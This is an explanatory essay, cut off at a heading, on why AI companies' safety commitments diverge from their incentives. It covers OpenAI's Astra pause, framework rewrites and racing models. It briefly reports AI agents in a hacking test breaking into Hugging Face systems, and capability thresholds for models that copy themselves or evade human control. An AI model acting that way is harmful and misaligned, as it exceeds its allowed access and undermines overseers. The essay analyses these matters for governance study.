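# Why AI companies' safety commitments diverge from their incentives

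## What does it mean for a safety commitment to diverge from incentives?

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI company that it will or will not do something to limit harm from its AI. Since 2023, companies have made many such commitments, mostly to test models before release, protect them from theft and misuse, and hold back when those protections are not ready. The same companies sell those models, compete to build better ones and owe their investors a return. A commitment diverges from incentives when keeping it would leave the company or its decision-makers worse off than weakening or ignoring it would.

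OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most common kind of promise, that if a model reaches a certain capability, a certain safeguard must come first. For cyberattacks, the highest-stakes capability level is called Critical. A model reaches it if it can, with no human guiding it, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such a target from a general instruction. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that point until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

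OpenAI had to act on its promise in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Around the same time it was dealing with a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the delays and extra computing that followed. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. It also added automated monitoring of its models, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

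OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" without giving a dollar figure. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* implies sales of roughly $109 million a day. Older models keep selling during a delay, so the company loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought, and perhaps some customers to a faster rival. Those extra sales are probably large, since the same article attributes the quarter's recovery partly to demand for OpenAI's more recent models.

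### Frameworks, pledges and laws

OpenAI's document is a safety framework, a published company policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A threshold is a level of capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, so the safeguards must already work during development. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

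A safeguard is any measure that keeps a capability from causing harm. Some safeguards work against malicious users, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring for suspicious accounts. Others work against a model that misbehaves unprompted, for instance by limiting what it can access. Security controls protect the model from theft. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready.

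METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. By the end of 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework, among them Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. So a company can have a framework without having made a pause commitment.

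Pledges to governments are shorter, and all signatories agree to the same text. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their systems internally and externally before release. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks, and four more joined later. Each company writes its own framework, so it decides the details of what it promises. Neither pledge carries a legal penalty of its own.

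A law differs from a voluntary commitment in who can change it and what follows a breach. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, but each company still chooses its own thresholds. The law therefore adds consequences for breaking a promise without specifying what the promise must contain, which may give a cautious legal department a reason to prefer looser wording. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies more of the content by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. However, the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn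 some practices into legal requirements.

### What an incentive structure contains

An incentive structure is the set of rewards, penalties and decision rights that determine which actions benefit a company and its staff. Revenue is the most visible part, and its growth can matter more than its level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's sales had been flat for two months and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. A company in that position has more reason to hurry a release than one ahead of its plan, even if both have the same revenue.

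Share prices reflect expected earnings, so investors can penalise a company for a safeguard before it has cost anything. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised buyers to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. The same analysts called safety central to Anthropic's brand, which also gives the company a commercial reason to keep its promises. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a public share sale. In it, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that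 Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which the company could cover only if it kept growing.

Rivals affect how much harm a safeguard prevents, as well as how much revenue the company loses by adopting it. Marginal risk is the risk a company's model adds to what rivals' models already create. If a competitor already sells a model that helps people break into networks, a second such model adds less harm than the first did, so a company that holds its model back loses customers while protecting fewer people. A competitor clause lets a company lower its own safety requirements if a rival proceeds without similar safeguards. OpenAI has such a clause and decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has released a system without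 similar safeguards, judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

Governments both regulate AI companies and buy from them, and these roles can create conflicting incentives. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model the same day OpenAI began releasing Astra, starting with businesses. OpenAI said that day that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. A company considering a delay has to consider both that regulators might punish a reckless release and that government buyers might choose a competitor.

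Staff have their own incentives, such as shares, promotion, loyalty to colleagues and, in many cases, sincere worry about the technology. Legal duties can support a safety commitment or conflict with it. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation requires it to balance shareholders' interests with responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios added that this could lead some investors to discount the stock.

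These pressures all work through the people who have the power to decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people closest to the evidence therefore advise the people responsible for revenue. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share and can, together with employees, overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its mission. Structural oversight means that outsiders inspect arrangements like these as well as the company's statements. They examine who makes decisions, who is paid for what, and what consequences follow a breach.

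### Kept, broken, rewritten

By its own account, OpenAI kept a safety promise with Astra even though this slowed the model's development and release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was at the Critical level and that the company had delayed parts of both. The large training run had resumed on 28 August under new security requirements. The pause covered only certain training and lasted two weeks, after which OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The delay was real, but it is hard to tell how much of it the promise caused, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into somebody else's systems, and the company had good reason to stop and repair its defences even without a promise.

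For the sixteen months before that, OpenAI had given up nothing by keeping the same promise. When it published the promise in April 2025, it stated that it had no model at the Critical level, so the promise did not yet restrict it. Any tally of kept commitments that includes such periods will make the company look better than it should.

Some signatories broke the Seoul pledge, which set a deadline of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published documents, still listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The index does not establish why. They may have lacked staff, lost interest or deliberately refused.

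Two other signatories, IBM and Samsung, did publish something, but METR counts neither among its twelve. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung issued a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. Samsung's is perhaps the better example of a promise kept in letter only, since the document has the right sort of title but the pledge concerned severe risks from the most capable models. A company whose models come nowhere near those risks may have little to write about them, though.

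A rewritten promise is harder to judge than any of these, because the company can comply fully with the new text while doing what the old one ruled out. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate opinion, from its framework and left it to the company's product usage rules. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with goals. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes these as goals the company publishes and grades itself against. Revisions are frequent. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A report that a company "met its commitments" is therefore incomplete unless it identifies the version and what the previous one required.

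### Drift, decoupling and safety-washing

A company can also weaken a commitment gradually, in its text or in practice, without openly deciding to abandon it. This is called commitment drift, and it involves no single event that an outsider could date. Suppose a company gives its testers six weeks for one model, four for the next because the launch date has moved, and ten days for the one after that. Each reduction has a reason, and nobody has decided to stop testing properly.

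In the study of organisations, decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily work, or between that work and its intended result. The two gaps call for different remedies. An inspector can find out from the records that nobody ran a required test, but the records will show no problem if staff ran the test faithfully and it failed to detect the danger.

Safety-washing is presenting a company, product or piece of research as safer, or as more useful for safety, than it is. The word is based on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. It spread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, and on related sites, though one participant remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers as early as 2018. The Forum's account included the example of a company that sets up a safety team,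 shows it to journalists and gives it little power. According to the same account, a company has less reason to do the work if the label alone earns the public's approval. A commenter there objected that one can measure a firm's carbon emissions, whereas nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the word could be used to attack anyone with a different research programme. That objection has force, and the charge is safest where someone can check a specific claim against a specific fact.

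In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the term more narrowly to research benchmarks, where a model's general gain in ability can pass for progress in safety.

### Honest promises and changed texts

A safety commitment can diverge from incentives without anyone lying. A company may sincerely commit to a pause when the threshold is years away. By the time a model reaches it, the company may have a hundred times the revenue, a rival a few weeks behind and different people in charge. These people may all believe in safety and still find the arguments for going ahead unusually persuasive. Some of those arguments will be good. A director who argues that the model adds little to the risk already posed by rivals' models may be rationalising, or may be right that a pause would protect nobody. Divergence describes what the company stands to gain or lose, so it can exist before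 anyone has acted badly, and even in a company that goes on to keep its promise.

A change of text does not show bad faith, because the early frameworks were the first of their kind. OpenAI said it revised its framework in 2025 because new training methods let it release better models more often, so it needed tests that it could run at that pace, and because a year's work across the industry had taught it which risks to prioritize. It dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels because, according to OpenAI, they had played no part in its decisions. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version "clearly better" in structure and credited it with addressing the danger of a misaligned model inside the company, but judged it "totally inadequate" overall, especially on that same danger.

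In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. That was reasonable, since safeguards are hard to specify for a model that does not yet exist, but it also told readers that OpenAI's strictest promise might change before it had to be kept. When Astra approached the threshold in August 2026, OpenAI announced a further revision together with the pause, and said the new version would bring its added safeguards together across training and release. When the revision appears, outsiders can compare the two texts and look for anything OpenAI may now do that it had earlier ruled out.

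## When does it pay a company to keep a safety promise?

A company usually benefits from publishing a safety commitment well before it has to give anything up to keep it. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to join, and businesses to share their data. Governments get some assurance that someone is watching for danger. Founders who expect later investors or successors to push for speed may also want a rule that makes it harder to speed up.

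A company can also make a promise to help prevent a law from passing. Economists call this pre-emptive self-regulation. Suppose a law would cost the industry $1 billion, and a joint pledge lowers the chance that it passes from 50% to 30%. The pledge is then worth $200 million to the industry. This doesn't have to hurt the public, since a pledge can take effect years before a law would. But the companies choose its terms, and they have little reason to include anything that would cost them more than the law.

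In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five large AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to adopt four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, noted that the accord sets no penalties and leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. The audits may lower risk on their own, and it is not known whether the signatories hoped to forestall legislation. But a promise made to forestall legislation benefits a company only while a law is likely, so the company has less reason to keep it when political attention moves elsewhere.

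### Talk, signals and due dates

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines cheap talk as messages that are costless, nonbinding and impossible to verify. Such messages can still be informative. For example, a worker who would be miserable in a job beyond her ability has no reason to overstate her ability to an employer. But the messages stop being informative when the speaker wants the same reaction whatever the truth is. Careful and careless AI companies both want the public to think they are careful, so cheap talk about safety doesn't help the public tell them apart.

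In most real cases, the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation. The speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and the talk is more informative the closer their preferences are. This suggests a fairly innocent explanation for some of the vagueness in safety frameworks. The public may reasonably believe a company when it says a model falls below a broad threshold, but not when it gives an exact probability of disaster.

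A false statement in a published framework can lose the company customers or lead to a lawsuit, so the framework is not quite cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can stay silent but cannot lie, at the other. The harder a commitment is for outsiders to check, the closer it is to cheap talk.

An expensive action can show that a company is serious about safety only if it would cost a careless company more. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed this for workers who use education to signal their ability to employers. In its example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, while a unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, the less productive workers won't study, because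 they would spend 1.5 to gain 1. The more productive workers will, because they spend only 0.75 for the same gain. Writing a safety framework probably costs a careless company about as much as a careful one, so publishing one doesn't show which kind of company wrote it. Giving outside testers early access is a better signal, because a careless company has more to fear from what they might find.

Even a sincere promise can become unattractive by the time it has to be kept. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best today but stops being best later, although nobody's aims have changed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of patents. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will invent. Once the invention exists, the best policy from then on is to let everybody copy it, and inventors who foresee this will not invent.

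A pause commitment has a similar structure. Staff join, customers sign contracts and legislators turn to other matters partly because of the promise. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company has already received those benefits and mostly faces the cost of delay. Kydland and Prescott argued that this problem arises even when the later decision-maker is far-sighted, because nothing makes him consider how people's expectations of his choice affected what they did earlier. They recommended fixed rules instead of discretion, but a company can change a rule it wrote for itself.

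### Keep, break or rewrite

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until certain safeguards are ready, the model is finished and the safeguards are not. It has three options:

- Keeping the promise costs g·d − v, where g is the profit lost per month of delay, d is the number of months, and v is the value the company places on the harm it avoids.
- Breaking the promise costs p·(R + F), where p is the chance that outsiders prove the breach, R is the resulting loss of reputation in money, and F is the legal penalty.
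- Rewriting the promise costs r, the smaller loss of reputation that follows from revising it openly.

The value v covers the cost of the lawsuits and lost customers that an accident would bring, plus whatever the company's leaders would pay to prevent harm even if the harm cost the company nothing. The company picks the cheapest option.

In this invented example, g is $50 million a month, d is three months, v is $100 million, p is 0.5, R is $400 million, F is $1 million and r is $60 million. Keeping the promise costs $50 million, breaking it $200.5 million and rewriting it $60 million, so the company keeps it. But the margin over rewriting is only $10 million. Rewriting becomes cheaper if a month's delay costs more than about $53 million, or if the delay lasts more than about six days longer than planned.

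| Case (costs in $ millions) | Keep | Break | Rewrite | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 50 | 200.5 | 60 | Keep |
| g ten times higher | 1,400 | 200.5 | 60 | Rewrite |
| g, R and r ten times higher | 1,400 | 2,000.5 | 600 | Rewrite |
| g, R, r and v ten times higher | 500 | 2,000.5 | 600 | Keep |
| g ten times higher, p = 0.1 | 1,400 | 40.1 | 60 | Break |
| g ten times higher, p = 0.1, F = $1 billion | 1,400 | 140 | 60 | Rewrite |

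Raising g tenfold while holding everything else fixed is somewhat unrealistic, since a bigger company usually has a bigger reputation to lose. If R and r also grow tenfold, rewriting the promise is still the best option, but breaking it becomes the worst of the three. A large company with a valuable name therefore has a strong reason to wait rather than openly break its promise.

Whether growth undermines the promise depends on v, the amount the company stands to lose from an accident. If v grows tenfold along with revenue, perhaps because more capable models can do more damage, the company still waits, as it did when it was small. It rewrites the promise when the delay would cost more than v plus r, the amount it stands to lose from bad publicity. That is most likely when revenue is growing faster than both v and r.

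The legal penalty F adds only to the cost of breaking a promise. The company in the fifth row, for which delay is expensive and outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of proving a breach, quietly ignores its promise. If a legislature raises the penalty from $1 million to $1 billion, the company rewrites the promise instead and releases the model on the same day as before. When a promise is this expensive to keep, penalties for breach alone push the company towards rewriting it. (With the original g of $50 million, the same increase would have moved the company from breaking its promise to keeping it.) The higher penalty still does some good, because staff, customers and legislators can see an open revision and respond to it.

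Getting the delay itself requires raising r. For instance, a rule might hold a company to its old text for any model already in training when the company revises that text. But a high r also makes it harder to correct honest mistakes, and early safety frameworks were bound to contain some. A company may promise less if it expects to have trouble changing its first version.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats the company as one decision-maker, but the people who would be blamed for a breach may not be the people whose shares would gain from an early release. Outsiders also cannot observe v, so they cannot tell a company that cares little about harm from one that has honestly concluded that the harm is small.

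### What rivals do to the calculation

If other companies would cause the same harm anyway, a pause prevents less of it and v falls. Suppose rivals' models would do 80% of the damage regardless. In the starting case, v drops from $100 million to $20 million, keeping the promise costs $130 million, and the company rewrites it. This is the marginal-risk argument in dollar terms, and Anthropic relied on a version of it when it dropped its pledge to pause. The argument's form is sound, but it is weak in practice because the company estimates its own marginal risk and saves money when the estimate is low.

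Competition can also reduce safety when no company has made a promise. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's score. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

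Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. The same cut adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = μ/(e·n). If that value exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, rising to 80% with five teams. If two teams care only half as much about who wins, they choose full safety.

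Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that giving teams information about capabilities raised the risk of disaster. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if both teams learn each other's as well. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader with a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

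This race has a single prize, and each team chooses its safety level once. AI companies, however, release models every few months and can react to one another, which greatly affects whether restraint can last.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop. In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each side prefers to stop as long as the other does too. The model above can produce a trust dilemma. Suppose that when a rival pauses, the company loses few customers by waiting, so g falls to $20 million, and its own pause prevents the full $100 million of harm. Keeping the promise then costs minus $40 million, so the company would wait even without a promise. If the rival goes ahead, keeping the promise costs $130 million, as before, and the company rewrites it. But a rival's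 pause might instead be a chance to capture the market for good. If each month of waiting gives up $90 million of that prize, keeping the promise costs $170 million, and the company goes ahead even if its rival has stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argued that a race between states to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma because racing is so dangerous for everyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputed that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, partly by arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concluded that fear of coming second makes players race however large the catastrophe. That would mean v stays near zero even then, which is plausible if a player thinks its own pause would hardly change the odds of disaster.

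Much of this dispute is about how large the potential harms and gains are. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states and found four possible outcomes, depending on these quantities. If losing control of the AI would do enough harm, both states pause. If the harm would be small compared with the advantage of winning, both race, especially if they are nearly level. Between these extremes, either each state pauses only if the other does, or the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

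Companies face the same kind of choice even if they care only about profit. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research risks a disaster that would end profits for both. At low risk, each firm continues whatever the other does. At high risk, each prefers to stop if its rival stops and continue if its rival continues. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and resume while safety research catches up. In that model, only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and mutual restraint are stable at intermediate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk.

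Their results on information partly reverse that of the 2013 model. If firms hide new capabilities until release, a firm can build a long lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. But a firm that can quickly confirm its rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. In the 2013 model, a team could use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Here a firm can also use it to reward restraint, which seems closer to the position of companies that meet in the market every few months.

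Public statements by company leaders fit the trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh report that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Such statements are themselves cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin considered two hunters who do very well if both hunt stag, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who is believed has good reason to keep it. It is still suspect, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also gains if the other hunts stag. Similarly, an AI company would like its rivals to expect it to pause, whether or not it intends to. Farrell and Rabin nevertheless suspected that talk would help a good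 deal in the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk between purely selfish players should achieve nothing, since going ahead remains best for each of them whatever anyone says.

In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule instead holds every lab to the same research share, chosen to serve their joint interest, the period grows to 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow part of the way, and the industry gets part of the benefit. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a published scenario and are not estimates, and Gan set the strength of competition so that labs would race at the assumed speed. The finding that one lab achieves less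 by slowing down alone is more believable, because its rivals remain free to continue.

### Can safety pay for itself?

So far a delay has only cost the company money, but customers may pay for the safety work done during it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that licenses an AI system to other firms. Those firms bear the costs when the system misbehaves, so they are willing to pay the provider for extra safety training or do some of it themselves. In the paper's model, the provider gains from investing in safety even without liability or loss of reputation, either of which would strengthen its incentive. In the starting example above, if better testing let the company recover $20 million for each month of delay, it would gain $10 million by keeping the promise and would have reason to delay even without one.

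The market rewards safety most when the harms would fall on the paying customer. A bank will pay to stop a model from leaking its account details, but it has much less reason to pay to stop the same model from helping a stranger build a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Liability can partly correct this by making the company compensate those third parties. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so even strict liability covers only part of a very large disaster. The market's reward for safety is therefore probably weakest for the severe harms that safety frameworks address.

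A more sceptical position is that outsiders should treat AI companies as ordinary profit-seekers, whatever their founders believe. Only large investors and technology firms can supply the money needed to train the best models, and a company that gave up returns for safety would lose that money to one that did not. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues similarly that Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power rule out a long delay, even if nobody involved is greedy. On this view, a safety framework will last until replacing it costs the company less than following it, and people who want safer AI should focus on legislation.

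That position can be reconciled with kept promises, since ordinary profit-seekers keep a promise whenever doing so is the cheapest option. It differs from the companies' own account only on whether v includes anything besides money. Most kept promises can't settle this, because keeping a cheap promise is consistent with either view. But it would be hard to describe a company as an ordinary profit-seeker if it waited three months at a cost of $500 million a month, when it could have revised the promise for far less and had no lawsuit or customer reaction to fear.

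## How have AI companies rewritten their commitments under pressure?

AI companies have had several chances to rewrite commitments that became burdensome. OpenAI replaced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) after sixteen months, in April 2025. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced a document from February 2025. xAI, the maker of Grok, published a draft that same month and a full framework in August 2025. Some of the changes below made a commitment stricter.

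| Company and date | Old wording | New wording | Pressure at the time | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only if risk after safeguards is "medium" or below | Release a High model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Faster releases and more rivals | The old way of testing safeguards was flawed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No provision about rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | More rivals | A careless rival limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve |
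| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Product rules cover persuasion | Faster releases and more rivals | Persuasion does not meet the criteria for severe harm |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Independent third parties "will" audit test results | Outside testing if OpenAI decides a release warrants it | Faster releases and more rivals | None in the change log |
| xAI, August 2025 | A draft covering only future models | Numerical limits, including one on dishonest answers | Grok 4 already on sale | The draft had promised a fuller version |
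| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for manipulation | A threshold for harmful manipulation | New European code of practice | Staying ahead of emerging risks |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | An "exploratory" approach to misaligned models | A tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | New laws in California and Europe | Some significant risks appear at lower capability |
| Meta, April 2026 | Threshold: the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Threshold: the model would "substantially contribute" to one | Launch of a new flagship model | Safety has to scale with the technology |

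### Competitor clauses

In 2025, OpenAI added its competitor clause, which let it lower its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI described this in its change log as clarifying its "focus on marginal risk", although the 2023 framework had given it no such permission. Outsiders could easily check one of the clause's four conditions, that OpenAI announce it was lowering its safeguards. They could perhaps check another, that it stay more protective than the rival, because OpenAI promised to share information supporting that claim.

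The condition about overall risk is looser, because almost any single company can conclude that it would add little risk. If four more developers each add 5% to the risk from the first dangerous model and each considers that negligible, total risk rises by 20%. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum standard, but a low one if the rival has almost no safeguards.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and OpenAI did not commit to announcing how this affects the judgment. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind also considers rivals' models when deciding whether a risk of misuse is acceptable, on the grounds that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. If similar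 public models have few protections, Google DeepMind considers the added risk from its own release probably low. It set no conditions like OpenAI's for using this argument.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to OpenAI's revision. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause to mean that none of the company's safety promises were fixed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more favourable, arguing that a public promise to stay safer than the rival was better than none, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit to inadequate safeguards. However, it did not trust the company to keep its promise to stay safer.

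In the previous section's comparison, a clause like this lowers r, the loss of reputation from openly revising a promise, because the company has warned everyone in advance. Open revision then becomes more attractive than a quiet breach, which is an improvement, but also more attractive than waiting.

### Moved thresholds and narrower scope

OpenAI's policy changed less than Goldman and Kahn's report suggests. They wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with suitable protections. The 2023 limit already applied to risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could have released a very capable model if its protections lowered the score to medium. OpenAI planned to measure that score by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. It later called this approach flawed, and the outside review agreed, because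 a determined user may still get a model to answer questions it refused in testing. But the review also criticized OpenAI for never specifying how much assurance "sufficiently minimize" requires.

OpenAI made some thresholds easier to reach and others harder. In 2023, one way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only in many well-protected critical systems, so a model reaches the threshold sooner. In 2026, OpenAI described Astra's abilities in almost exactly the newer terms. Those abilities would not have met the 2023 version of this test, although Astra might still have qualified under the alternative test, which concerns planning and carrying out novel attacks.

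The threshold for AI research moved the other way. In 2023, a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. Since 2025, a model must either be a superhuman research scientist or produce a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Under the second criterion, a company would have to stop only after months of very fast progress.

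OpenAI also used to count a model as Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction, and required safeguards that reduced the risk before development could continue. In 2025 OpenAI made this ability a "research category", and its listed response is to make it a tracked category. OpenAI said it did not yet understand how the harm would occur well enough for the stricter treatment. That may well be true, but the change replaced a condition on development with a plan to write one later.

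A company can narrow the scope of its commitments without changing any threshold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose, though he was glad it had updated the framework at all. Scope also depends on how companies define "frontier". The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of the term as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. OpenAI did widen its framework's scope in one respect, by explicitly covering significant AI agents that it uses only internally.

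### The removal of persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks. At the Medium level, a model could write something as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece. At the Critical level, it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, an ability OpenAI described as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

In 2025 OpenAI required every tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the dangers persuasion posed needed society-wide solutions. It kept its rules against using its products for political campaigning and said it would continue investigating influence operations.

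Oren Etzioni, the founder of a group that fights AI-manipulated content, thought removing persuasion from the framework was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher at Brookings, objected that persuasion could be existentially dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. But an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and harder to define than help with a weapon. The outside review of the framework also concluded that the removal was probably right.

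OpenAI's argument works for the lower levels of its old scale, where monitoring real use probably reveals more than a laboratory test. It is weaker at the highest levels, because a model that could talk almost anyone into anything would do severe harm by most definitions, and a company would want to know about that ability before release. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable also tends to exclude slow damage to public opinion, however large. Bogen said, more generally, that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems seemed to be approaching it.

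A risk that seems to have been dropped from a company's framework is sometimes still covered under another name. Google DeepMind (2024) listed autonomy as a separate domain in its first framework. The 2026 version has no such domain, but under it the company tracks whether a model has the stealth and situational awareness needed to evade human control.

### From "will" to "may" and "recommended"

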